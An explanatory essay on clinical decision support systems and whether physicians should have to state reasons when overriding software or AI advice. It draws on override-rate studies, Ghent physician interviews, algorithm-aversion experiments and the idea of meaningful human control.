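# Overruling AI Clinical Advice Only With Stated Reasons

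## Decision support, alerts and overrides

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. It may recommend a test, propose a dose, or warn that a drug the physician is about to order reacts badly with one the patient already takes. An override is a clinician's decision to act against the advice. Many systems allow a free override, which needs no explanation. Others have a reason requirement, which allows an override only after the clinician states a reason. Stating a reason takes time and invites scrutiny, but some physicians in Ghent, Belgium, have said they would rather work under this requirement.

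*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, an evidence review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, traces the rationale for decision support to Clement McDonald, an early figure in medical computing. McDonald argued in 1976 that many medical errors come from human limits in processing information, and that more training would not remove them but a computer could take over the repetitive checking. Researchers built the early systems for their own hospitals, where they tested and changed them. A 2009 US law then paid hospitals and practices to adopt electronic health records, and the later conditions for payment included automatic checks for drug interactions and drug allergies. Between 2013 and 2014, the share of non-federal acute care hospitals with a certified electronic record rose from 59% to 97%. Most decision support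 now comes ready-made from vendors and fits local practice less closely.

### Fixed rules and learned models

A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written, such as showing a warning if the record lists drug A and the physician orders drug B. The number of warnings can depend heavily on how people write those conditions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai, where in April 2024 pharmacists revised the dosage rule for one nasal spray in children aged 3 to 11. The software had flagged two to four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of the spray before the revision, and it flagged 3,022 in May.

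Developers build a machine-learned system by fitting a model to the records of many past patients instead of writing its conditions by hand. The model turns a new patient's data into an estimate, such as the chance that someone in intensive care is developing sepsis, or into a recommended treatment. It can take in more facts than a hand-written rule, and AHRQ hopes that machine learning will make alerts more relevant to the individual patient. But a physician who disagrees with the model has less information on which to base her objection. She can read a fixed rule and see which condition does not fit her patient, whereas a learned model may give her only the estimate. Most research on overrides concerns rule-based medication alerts, and its findings may not apply to machine-learned systems.

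### How the advice arrives

Both kinds of advice usually reach the clinician through the electronic health record. For example, when a physician selects a drug on the ordering screen, the software compares the order with the other drugs, diagnoses and laboratory results on file, and shows a message if it finds a match. If the record software and the advice come from different companies, the two programs need a common format. One such format is CDS Hooks, a standard from the health data standards organisation HL7. The record software calls an outside service at set points in the clinician's work, called "hooks", and the service returns its advice as a "card" to display on the screen.

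The standard also lets the record software report whether the clinician accepted or overrode each card. The clinician can explain an override by choosing a reason from a list on the card or writing a comment, but HL7 makes the reason field optional. Anyone who wants to require a reason has to add that rule.

An interruptive alert appears unrequested and breaks into the clinician's work. It is also obstructive if it stops the planned action until the clinician does something or changes the plan. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found support from randomised trials only for interruptive alerts. Studies of passive alerts, which do not interrupt, also reported good results, but none were randomised.

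### One order under five degrees of control

An invented case shows how these arrangements affect a decision. A man of seventy takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, because he has a mechanical heart valve. He also has a weakened immune system and has caught *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, for which the standard treatment is the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* explains that this antibiotic probably inhibits an enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and that it also disturbs the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting. The studies it covers found a roughly 2.7- to 5-fold increase in hospital admissions for bleeding. The physician knows this but has decided that the pneumonia is the greater danger, and she plans to lower the warfarin dose and test the patient's clotting every day.

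Suppose first that the hospital's system gives advice only on request. The physician sees no warning unless she runs the drug list through an interaction checker, and she places the order without checking because she already knows about the interaction. A colleague who had never heard of it could also place the order without seeing a warning. Clinicians often leave voluntary help unused. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, pooled 55 studies of systems that clinicians could decline to open, or could ignore when they opened automatically. Most of the systems were built on disease guidelines. Clinicians used them on an average of 34.2% of possible occasions. Only about one in eight eligible studies reported use, so the true average could well be different.

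A physician can close a dismissible alert with one click. The kidney-transplant system in *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* worked this way. It checked each change in drugs or laboratory values against fixed rules and graded its alerts red, orange or yellow, but the physician could carry on without responding even to a red alert. Dismissing an alert takes a second or two, and the record looks the same whether the physician made a considered decision or clicked carelessly.

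Under a reason requirement the alert is obstructive, and the order waits until she enters something like "*Pneumocystis* pneumonia, warfarin reduced, daily clotting tests". What happens to that entry determines how strong the requirement is:

- Recorded reasons: any entry suffices. The order goes through at once, and it would have gone through if she had typed "other".
- Reviewed reasons: the order goes through, and someone examines the entry afterwards. A pharmacist might read it the next morning and ring her about the dose, when the patient has already had the drug.
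- Approved reasons: someone must accept the entry before the order goes ahead. The patient waits for the pharmacist, and the physician no longer decides alone.

A system requires reasons only if clinicians cannot leave the reason box empty. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia overrode 95% of rule-based alerts, and 37.7% had no reason on file.

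The three strengths are also hard to tell apart in working systems. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a physician who wants to override a warning against a contraindicated drug pair must contact a pharmacist for a password, which changes daily, and then select a reason on the screen. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes the pharmacist as a source of the password and of information, and mentions no power to refuse, so this step may not be approval even though it resembles it. Physicians still overrode 111 of 170 alerts, and chose "others" as the reason for nearly all of these overrides.

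At the Shanghai hospital's middle level of review, the physician must revise a flagged prescription or write a reason for keeping it, but doesn't need a pharmacist's approval. If a pharmacist is online, the reason goes to the pharmacist, and no response within 30 seconds counts as consent. If the pharmacist objects, the physician can reject the objection, write down why, and issue the prescription anyway. The chance of any discussion is small, since pharmacists reviewed only about 1% of the year's flagged prescriptions.

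A hard stop blocks an action, and the clinician cannot override it alone. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) counts as hard stops both blocks that nobody can lift and blocks that a third party can lift. Requiring a third party to approve the clinician's reasons is therefore a kind of hard stop. If nobody can lift the block, our physician must choose a second-best antibiotic, take a man with a mechanical valve off warfarin, or find a way around the system. Some hospitals go further and remove an option from the ordering screen, as in three of the studies that *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* examined.

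*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reports a trial of a rule-based block on this same pair of drugs. The trial randomised 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals. Half were assigned to an alert that called the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. They could override it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering the prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia as the reason. For the other half, pharmacists continued to phone prescribers about the risk. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% of the matching occasions in the comparison group.

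The effect was large, but the measure counted every reorder as a failure, including justified ones. Four patients in the alert group had necessary treatment delayed or omitted. Two went without the antibiotic and two without warfarin, for up to three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The ethics board had at first doubted whether it was right to deny the alert to the comparison group, but it ended the trial early.

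The Shanghai figures show the same gradient across the levels of a single rule-based system. Tang and colleagues found that physicians withdrew 0.99% of flagged prescriptions after only a reminder, 54.2% when they had to revise or give a reason, and 96.91% when the system required a revision. But the hospital did not assign prescriptions to the levels at random, and a dosage error is easier to correct than a disputed indication, so the figures do not establish how much of the difference came from the level itself.

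Studies use the terms "soft stop" and "hard stop" inconsistently. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a soft stop lets the physician continue but requires a reason. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually requires only an acknowledgement. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on, which would include an alert that only asks for a reason. A finding that "hard stops work" may therefore refer to alerts that prevent the clinician from proceeding or to alerts that only require a reason.

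### Override rates and alert fatigue

Clinicians override most medication alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 observational studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The rates vary partly by type of alert. For example, they ranged from 46% to 95% for drug allergy alerts and from 82% to 96.8% for dose alerts. AHRQ has moderate confidence that the override rate is high but very little confidence in any exact figure. Rates also depend on how alerts are counted. Nasuhara and colleagues reduced the 1,449 alerts in the Hokkaido log to 170 by merging repeats for the same patient, drug pair and physician.

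It is tempting to read a 90% override rate as nine warnings in ten ignored at the patient's peril. That would follow only if most alerts deserved obedience. Carli and colleagues, whose 2018 review AHRQ summarises, looked at the positive predictive value of medication alerts, meaning the share of alerts that are clinically relevant. It ran from 8% to 83%, with most results between 20% and 40%. Suppose that the right response to a relevant alert is always to change the order, and to an irrelevant one always to carry on. A physician who never made a mistake would then have an override rate of

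override rate = 1 − positive predictive value

If 30 of every 100 alerts are relevant, a physician who makes no mistakes would override the other 70. If 20–40% are relevant, her override rate would be 60–80%, well inside the range that Poly and colleagues report. This calculation leaves out cases where she rightly keeps a drug after a relevant alert and watches the patient more closely. Counting those overrides would make her rate even higher.

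Even alerts with the most serious labels can be mostly unhelpful. At the large teaching hospital studied in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. Half of all the alerts came from a single pairing of two kinds of blood thinner, and others fired because the rules did not use patient data such as heart-rhythm measurements. In a comparison that AHRQ cites, a system that used each patient's own data was more accurate than another system and produced 93% fewer alerts for the same patients.

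A clinician who overrides an alert may still have taken the risk into account. In *Clinical reasoning in the context of active decision support during medication prescribing* (2017), Horsky, Aarts, Verheul and their co-authors had 32 clinicians think aloud while responding to interaction alerts. When alerts were high-severity, the clinicians tried to lower the risk, mostly by monitoring the patient or adjusting a dose. They treated the alert as one fact among several, as the physician in the warfarin case does.

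Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, call overrides of machine-learned recommendations the most valuable data a system produces, because an override can reveal a fact missing from the record or a real clinical disagreement. They acknowledge that a clinician may also override good advice for lack of the skill to carry it out. They work for a company that is developing their approach and have not yet published a test of it.

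A high override rate does not show that physicians considered the alerts they dismissed. In what is known as alert fatigue, clinicians who see dozens of irrelevant alerts a day become habituated and begin to close them unread, including the one that matters. Finding out whether a physician considered an alert requires judging individual overrides, and reviewers who tried this got very uneven results.

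### Four outcomes of advice

Any such judgement has to separate whether the advice was correct for the patient from whether the clinician followed it. In the warfarin case, the advice against combining the drugs is incorrect for the man with pneumonia, although the pharmacology behind it is sound. The same advice is correct for another warfarin patient who has a mild bladder infection that a safer antibiotic would cure.

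| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct (bladder infection) | Correct acceptance: the patient gets the safer antibiotic | Wrong override: the patient runs a needless risk of bleeding |
| Advice incorrect (*Pneumocystis* pneumonia) | Wrong acceptance: the patient goes without the best treatment | Correct override: the patient gets the drug, with closer monitoring |

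An override rate counts correct and wrong overrides together. It reveals even less about wrong acceptances, which look like ordinary compliance. Alert fatigue produces wrong overrides, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, produces wrong acceptances. Singh and colleagues give the example of a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations, and whose agreement is therefore almost no evidence of the recommendations' quality. Requiring a reason adds work only when the clinician overrides. This may stop some wrong overrides, but it can also push a physician with a sound objection into accepting wrong advice.

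## What physicians in Ghent said they wanted

The claim that some physicians would rather explain an override than be free to override without giving a reason comes from interviews at one hospital. In the summer of 2021, Ghent University Hospital was preparing to replace its electronic health record, which had no decision support, with one that did. Wim Van Biesen, a kidney specialist there, and four colleagues from nephrology, intensive care and bioethics wanted to learn what kind of support the hospital's physicians would accept. In July and August, Van Biesen interviewed 30 of them: 15 senior staff, 8 junior staff and 7 trainees.

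The team published the results in two papers. *An exploration of expectations and perceptions of practicing physicians* (Van Biesen, Van Cauwenberge and colleagues, 2022) reports how all 30 physicians ranked a set of possible systems and what they said while ranking them. The ethics paper, *Many roads lead to Rome* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022), contains most of the discussion of the preference for giving reasons. It analyses the recordings of 24 of the interviews and does not explain why it leaves out the other six.

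### Sorting thirty statements

The physicians read four short cases. The first two concerned drug orders, the third a diagnostic problem that called for scans, and the fourth a complicated patient for whom a more advanced system offered help. Each case came with several statements, 30 in all, about what a hypothetical system might do. One statement in the first case described a system that obstructed the physician and gave no explanation.

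The physicians then did a Q-sort, a method for studying opinions in which people rank statements against one another. A physician can approve of safety, speed and independence all at once in an ordinary questionnaire, but in a Q-sort she has to put one of them higher. The researchers then compare whole rankings using factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find groups of people who sorted the statements similarly. This can show that a point of view exists and which opinions go together in it, but not how common it is among physicians in general, especially with 30 volunteers from one hospital.

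The statements differed in how well the system explained its advice, how it expressed uncertainty, whether it interrupted or obstructed the physician, and how hard the clinical task was. The team did not set out to vary whether physicians had to explain an override. The cases also did not indicate whether the imagined system used fixed rules or a learned model. The ethics paper calls the system "the AI" throughout, but its findings cannot be attributed specifically to machine-learned advice.

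Obstruction produced the clearest reaction. Nearly all the physicians disliked it strongly, although some made exceptions:

| Case | Physicians placed in a group | What the groups preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drug order | 27 of 30 | The largest group, of 15, strongly disliked obstruction, but less so if the system suggested an alternative. For a group of six, an explanation and practical suggestions softened the dislike. |
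| 2. Drug order | 16 of 30 | A group of seven strongly disliked obstruction in general but rated it very positively when it served safety. For a group of three, safety did not make up for it. |
| 3. Diagnostic tests | 19 of 30 | Two groups of eight strongly disliked obstruction. A group of two put safety first. |
| 4. Complex problem | 23 of 30 | A group of eight wanted advice with reasoning behind it and the final decision left to them. A group of six cared most about their own contribution. |

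The seven physicians in the second case are the best numerical evidence that concern for safety can outweigh a dislike of obstruction. But they were seven of 30, and 14 of the others did not fall into any of the four groups for that case, so the figures do not show that most physicians held this view. Six of the seven trainees belonged to one of the groups that rated obstruction very negatively in the third case, so the dislike was not limited to senior staff protecting their independence.

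In the third case, Van Biesen and colleagues list statement 3D among those showing that two physicians put safety ahead of avoiding obstruction, but then report that no group ranked 3D positively. Perhaps the two disliked it less than others did. A group of two is also too small to support much of a conclusion.

### The case for giving a reason

The claim about reasons comes from remarks the physicians made while sorting. According to Van Biesen and colleagues, the physicians would accept obstruction if it increased safety, if the system adjusted it to the user's level of expertise, or if the user could depart from the advice by explaining why. The ethics paper reports that many respondents preferred having to justify overruling the system to being able to overrule it without explanation.

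Respondent 2 is the only physician quoted as stating this preference. This physician's favourite system would let users overrule it "only when they give the reason why they did so", with the aim "to avoid physicians making unsafe decisions". The reason was meant as a safeguard at the moment of decision. Some respondents also said that explanations from experts could help improve the system.

Respondent 20 also favoured restraint, but argued for blocking certain actions and did not mention reasons. The respondent said blocking could be good "when you are dealing with cowboys", meaning physicians who think they know best, and could protect them from themselves. Respondent 4 thought it dangerous that a physician could close a pop-up and change nothing, and wanted the pop-up to make sure that behaviour had changed. Requiring a reason would not ensure this, because a physician could type one and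 carry on as planned.

Respondent 16 disagreed, saying that the computer should not be allowed to block a physician, who might or might not think about its suggestions. They said, "I always want to do what I want." They also believed that a system with all the necessary information would often be more reliable than a human, so their objection did not depend on the machine being less reliable. Because the complaint was about being blocked, respondent 16 might not have rejected a requirement to give reasons. But they also said, "I have my reasons to do what I do", and a physician who feels that way may well think that having reasons is enough and that the software should not ask for them.

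These views are hard to place on a single scale because the study never specifies the alternative to requiring a reason. If the alternative was a system that blocks the order outright, respondent 2's choice to proceed with a reason would show a preference for more freedom, but if it was a free override, the same choice would show a preference for less. The ethics paper adopts the second reading and concludes that the respondents wanted only "a very limited version of control". Respondent 2 does treat the reason as a check on unsafe decisions, which fits that reading, but does not name the alternative, and the paper does not rank the options.

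Van Biesen and colleagues define obstruction in two ways, which adds to the difficulty. In their method, an alert is obstructive if the physician has to perform some unplanned action before continuing, which would include typing a reason. In their discussion, an alert is obstructive if the physician cannot bypass it and has to change her plan, which a reason requirement does not make her do. The physicians' strong dislike of obstruction therefore counts against reason requirements under the first definition but has little to do with them under the second.

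The physicians also did not specify how strong the requirement should be. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues write of a "good reason", which implies that someone judges the reason. Respondent 2 asked only that the physician give a reason. A physician willing to record a reason could easily object to waiting for a pharmacist to approve it, and the interviews do not distinguish between the two arrangements.

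One sentence in the ethics paper, shortly before the concluding remarks, states the finding backwards. According to it, many respondents argued that physicians "should not be allowed to overrule the AI when they ...", provided that they tell the system their reasons. Taken literally, this would forbid the overrides that respondent 2 wanted to permit. The word "not" is almost certainly a slip for "only", because the sentence refers back to the earlier passage on the preference.

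### How much the interviews can support

Neither paper counts the physicians who wanted a requirement to state reasons. The ethics paper refers to "many" respondents and, a few lines later, "multiple" respondents. The other paper, which draws on the same series of interviews, uses "some". These words could describe as few as two or three physicians, and the papers quote only one.

The finding's placement is also odd. In the ethics paper, it first appears in the discussion, with respondent 2's remark. It is absent from the results, where the section on final responsibility quotes respondents 1, 11, 15 and 16. Van Biesen and colleagues mention the condition about explaining a deviation in their abstract and discussion. Their results on interruption list greater safety as a benefit and tunnel vision, loss of human control, alert fatigue and paperwork as drawbacks, but do not mention giving reasons.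 The rankings come closest to the condition in the first case, where the main concern for a group of five was interruption that the physician could overrule. The description of that group does not specify whether overruling required an explanation.

The text of the articles does not make clear whether the interviewer offered the physicians a reason requirement or they thought of it themselves. Respondent 2 talks of "my preferred option", and the ethics paper refers to a "version" of the system that respondents preferred, as though they were choosing from a list. But the same paper then says that multiple respondents "suggested" the option. The articles describe the 30 statements by their features and leave the wording to an appendix. The difference matters because a physician who proposes a duty to explain has presumably felt some need for one, while a physician who ranks it above three worse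 statements may only find it tolerable.

Two pairs of researchers sorted the remarks into themes separately before comparing their results, and two of the team later went back through all the recordings to look for views they had missed. The interviews were weaker than the analysis. Van Biesen and colleagues state that the interviewer conceived the study, helped to design the cases, conducted every session and drafted the paper. He also worked at the same hospital as the physicians he was interviewing, and he recorded them. A physician might hesitate to tell him that she would rather not account for her decisions. When Medlock, Eslami and colleagues (2017), in *For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?*, interviewed Dutch physicians to prepare a survey, their clinical advisers warned that recording would encourage people to give the answers they thought they ought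 to give, so the team took handwritten notes instead. It is impossible to tell how much the recording and the interviewer's role affected the Ghent answers, but any effect probably made accountability look more popular than it was.

The larger problem is that the physicians had used electronic records for years but had hardly any experience of decision support within them. Van Biesen and colleagues noticed that the physicians spoke of alert fatigue only as a theoretical problem, and suggest they had not yet met it in their daily work. The physicians did expect to dislike it. Respondent 1 did not want "199 notifications", and respondent 5 did not want to be bothered with unimportant news. But they were judging the requirement to give reasons by imagining one case at a time.

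Even a physician who makes no mistakes may have to override 60–80% of rule-based drug alerts. If she sees 40 on a busy day, a universal reason requirement would have her write roughly 24 to 32 explanations, nearly all of them about why a warning did not apply. Respondent 2 may have had in mind one serious warning and one considered reply. A physician could want that and still detest explaining every override, and the interviews don't show how many would have changed their minds after a month of doing so.

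Physicians who work with real reason fields don't always use them to explain their decisions, as the "others" entries at Hokkaido and the missing reasons at the two Saudi hospitals show. A physician's support for the idea in an interview is therefore a poor guide to what she will enter on the screen. These records don't prove that prescribers object to explaining themselves, because someone who picks "others" may resent the question, be in a hurry, or have a good reason that the list doesn't include.

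### The final say and the duty to explain

The evidence that physicians want the last word is firmer. Almost all the Ghent respondents thought that physicians should keep final responsibility for clinical actions. Respondent 11 said, "The final choice should always stay with the physician." Van Cauwenberge and colleagues sort the motives into three overlapping kinds. Some respondents wanted to remain in control. Others wanted to know what was going on, and these were more open to persuasion. Respondent 15 said that physicians would be more willing to follow a suggestion if it came with more information. The third motive was professional autonomy. Respondent 1, who did not want the system "to order me around", seemed to have more than one of these motives.

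The respondents were happy to hand over work they regarded as administrative to the system. They resisted its use in diagnosis or the choice of treatment, and several said they would resist even if it performed well. Respondent 20, who wanted cowboys restrained, also complained that "they are trying to take the decisions out of our hands".

Other groups of physicians have expressed similar wishes. The Ghent ethics paper cites an earlier interview study of British general practitioners as evidence that users of decision support value their freedom highly. Targeting AI's *Nothing works without the doctor* describes interviews with experienced kidney specialists who had tried an AI-driven system in a simple scenario, so they had at least a little of the practical experience that the Ghent physicians lacked. Its title indicates that physicians expect to remain essential.

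None of this shows whether physicians would accept a reason requirement, because a physician can have the final say and still have to explain her decision, as a judge does in a written opinion. She keeps the final choice under a free override, recorded reasons or reviewed reasons, and loses it only when somebody else must approve her reason first. Respondent 11's statement is therefore incompatible with approved reasons, but it gives no reason to prefer a free override to recorded or reviewed reasons, or the reverse, even if every physician in a survey agreed with it.

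Even though the demand for a reason is compatible with what the physicians wanted and never stops them from proceeding, some may regard it as an insult to their judgement. Some of the Ghent physicians' complaints also suggest a more practical objection, which is that they wanted to be able to argue with a system as they would with a colleague. Respondent 1 pointed out that a colleague can defend a suggestion and listen to the reply, whereas with the machine "it ends with a suggestion". A reason box lets physicians reply, but unless a person reads the entry or the software can respond to it, they still can't have the conversation they said they missed.

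Medlock and colleagues surveyed doctors who were closer to using such a system than the physicians in Ghent. In 2011 they questioned general practitioners in an Amsterdam network that planned to introduce rule-based support for the care of elderly patients. By then, 89% of Dutch practices used some form of decision support. For each of 20 rules, the survey asked doctors how they would want to receive the reminder and whether they would turn it on. A typical rule called for blood tests within two weeks of starting a patient on an ACE inhibitor, a common blood-pressure drug. Of the 43 doctors due to receive the new system, 28 answered for at least one rule.

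More than half of those responding would have turned on support for 17 of the 20 rules. They chose the more interruptive form, such as a pop-up, in 54% of answers and a quieter one, such as an item on a task list, in 35%. The rest chose both. This does not necessarily contradict Ghent, where nearly everyone disliked interruptions, because a pop-up does not have to obstruct anyone, and the Dutch doctors were picking reminders for particular rules, most of which they already agreed with. They were more likely to want support where they saw a gap between how often a rule should be followed and how often their practice followed it, although with so few doctors the size of that effect is very uncertain. Their most common reasons for wanting support were that they were responsible for the action and that they might forget it. They seem to have accepted interruption to avoid forgetting something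 they thought important, much as the group of seven in Ghent accepted obstruction for the sake of safety.

The survey had no question about justifying a decision to ignore a reminder, so it cannot confirm or refute the Ghent preference. But it raises doubt about whether the Ghent physicians wanted the requirement for themselves or for others. In 28% of the cases where the Dutch doctors declined support for a rule, one reason they gave was that they did not want it themselves but it could be useful for others. One physician in the preparatory interviews said, "I know this, so I don't need support", and then worried about what happened on the wards. In Ghent, respondent 20 spoke of "people who think they know it best", and respondent 2 of physicians making unsafe decisions. In the quoted remarks, neither said that they might make unsafe decisions themselves.

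The physicians may have wanted rules for themselves as well as for their colleagues. Respondent 2 called the arrangement "my preferred option", and a physician can sincerely want a safeguard that she expects to need less often than others do. Still, it is easier to support a policy that will mostly restrain other people than one that requires explaining one's own decisions thirty times a day. A survey could distinguish these two kinds of support by asking physicians who already work with alerts to choose between overriding freely and having to give a reason that is recorded, reviewed or approved, first for themselves and then for their colleagues. The survey would tell them how many reasons a day each choice would require.

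## What kind of control a duty to give reasons leaves

Van Cauwenberge and colleagues use the preference for giving reasons to argue that physicians want less control than they claim. They start from the final responsibility that almost all the Ghent respondents wanted physicians to keep, and find three demands in it:

- The physician should feel that she is in charge. The authors add that this feeling matters more than the control she actually has.
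- She should have some idea of what she is doing. General information about the suggestion is enough, and she need not understand how the system arrived at it.
- She should be able to overrule the system at any time.

The authors think a designer could easily meet the demands for a feeling of control and for some information. They call the power to overrule "highly demanding", because it would truly keep the physician in charge. But many respondents preferred a system that let them overrule it only if they gave a good reason. The authors infer that even the demand for the power to overrule is weaker than it looks, and that the respondents wanted only "a very limited version of control".

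### Deciding, explaining and judging reasons

The inference works only if having to explain takes away much of the power to overrule. A physician who can freely overrule the AI has the power to decide what the patient gets, the freedom not to explain her decision, and the authority to judge what counts as a good reason for it. A hospital can take away some of these and leave the rest.

Take the physician who wants to give trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a man on warfarin because he has *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. The strength of the requirement determines what she loses:

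| | Who decides on the order | Must she explain? | Who judges her reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | The physician | No | The physician |
| Recorded reasons | The physician | Yes | The physician |
| Reviewed reasons | The physician | Yes | A reviewer, after the order has gone through |
| Approved reasons | The physician and the approver, or in effect the approver alone | Yes | The approver, before the order goes through |

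If the prescriber only has to record her reasons, she loses only the freedom not to explain. If a pharmacist has to approve them, he judges whether the pneumonia justifies the risk of bleeding. She may still decide in practice, for example if the hospital has told its pharmacists to accept every order for *Pneumocystis*. If the pharmacist can refuse because he would have chosen another drug, she no longer decides even in practice. If her reasons are reviewed later, tonight's order stands, but a reviewer who calls her reason a poor one may change what she orders for the next patient.

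The design of the form also matters. Suppose she has to pick a reason from a list with no "other" option and no space for comments, and the list omits *Pneumocystis*. She must then enter a false reason or give up the order. Although nobody reviews her entry, whoever wrote the list has already decided what counts as a good reason.

A physician's control can therefore fairly be called "very limited" if someone else must approve her reasons, but not if she only has to record them. When she agrees to record them, she agrees to be answerable for the treatment, but she still chooses it herself.

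The respondents seem to have meant one of the weaker forms. Under the condition that Van Biesen and colleagues report, the user must explain a deviation, but there is no mention of anyone's consent. They add that physicians who can overrule the system are spared the frustration of being forced into decisions they consider wrong in exceptional cases. An approver who could refuse would cause the same frustration. Only the word "good" in the ethics paper suggests that approval is needed.

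Van Biesen and colleagues also report that some respondents would let a user overrule the AI if the user was senior enough *or* gave an explanation. Under that rule, a senior physician might never have to explain overruling it. But all of this wording is the researchers' own, so we can't tell from it what the physicians had in mind.

### The feeling of control

Van Cauwenberge and colleagues quote no respondent to support their claim that feeling in control matters more than being in control. The nearest evidence is in the companion paper, where Van Biesen and colleagues found it remarkable that most respondents were satisfied with any explanation of the system's advice, correct or not, because it gave them a means of control. Respondent 4 said that transparency "provides control over the final decision". But an explanation gives a physician no new power to decide, and a wrong one could mislead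 her, so she might feel more in control while actually having less control.

Experiments outside medicine have tested how much control people need before they will use an imperfect algorithm. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three such studies. In the first, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a mathematics test. They had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model built on data from thousands of students, which resembles machine-learned advice more than fixed rules. The researchers told them the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

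Among participants who had to either use the model's predictions unchanged or rely entirely on their own, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among participants who could move each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount.

The second study, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the model's predictions. When they could not change them at all, 47% chose to use the model. When they could change them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. Lowering the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to this choice. Participants allowed to move a prediction by 2 percentiles moved it by only 1.33 on average.

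In the third study, 818 people online made ten predictions by an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and chose a method for ten more. Those who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could adjust them freely, and both groups were more satisfied than people who had to accept them. In the second round, people who chose the limited adjustment were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. People had picked these methods themselves, but those offered the limited adjustment also did better on average than those offered free adjustment, whichever method they chose.

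These results fit the Ghent claim that a little control goes a long way. Participants could change the predictions, if only slightly, so the results do not show that people are content with an illusion of control. The effect also extends to predictions made by people. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that permission to adjust raised the share of people willing to use another person's predictions from 21% to 41%, about as much as it raised the share willing to use the algorithm's, from 46% to 69%.

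These experiments differ greatly from hospital practice. Our physician cannot adjust the warning about warfarin by two percentiles, since she either orders the antibiotic or does not. Her situation is closest to that of the participants who could overrule half of the predictions, and they could change the ones they picked however they liked. No participant had to give a reason for changing a prediction, and none had information about the students that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when the forecaster has important information that the algorithm lacks, as physicians often do. The experiments make it plausible that physicians would accept a restricted override, but they cannot show that it would leave a physician enough control to protect her patient.

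### Meaningful human control

Van Cauwenberge and colleagues turn to the debate over autonomous weapons for a standard of actual control. Campaigners and governments had demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force without a detailed theory of it, and the concept is still vague and contested in law, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a philosophical account that they hoped engineers could design for.

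They argue that a person can take part in a system's operation without controlling it. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on takes part, but may lack the information or the options to affect anything that matters. A physician who closes dozens of alerts a day without reading them is in much the same position.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it can respond to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic may see that someone in the street needs help but be unable to make himself go out. He recognises a strong reason but cannot act on it, so his process is not responsive enough. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of her own process, and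 can't blame it for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend these ideas from one person's mind to people and machines acting together, and arrive at two conditions.

*Tracking* requires the decision-making system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is what the system would do if the circumstances were different. One example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background of most wolf pictures. It gave good results, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

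*Tracing* requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one designer or user who has a proper moral understanding of it.

The warfarin case can serve as a test of tracking. If the man had a mild bladder infection instead of pneumonia, the right order would change, but a fixed rule that checks only the drug list would give the same warning. The physician can tell the cases apart. The software alone therefore fails to track the reasons that matter here, but the software and the physician together can, as long as she can overrule it.

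Van Cauwenberge and colleagues conclude that the respondents' idea of control requires neither condition. On tracking, they point out that the respondents would rather have a right to overrule the system than have someone program it to comply with factual, ethical and legal concerns. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system whose behaviour has to respond to reasons. A physician's override is one way the system can respond to reasons, so the respondents' preference does not conflict with tracking.

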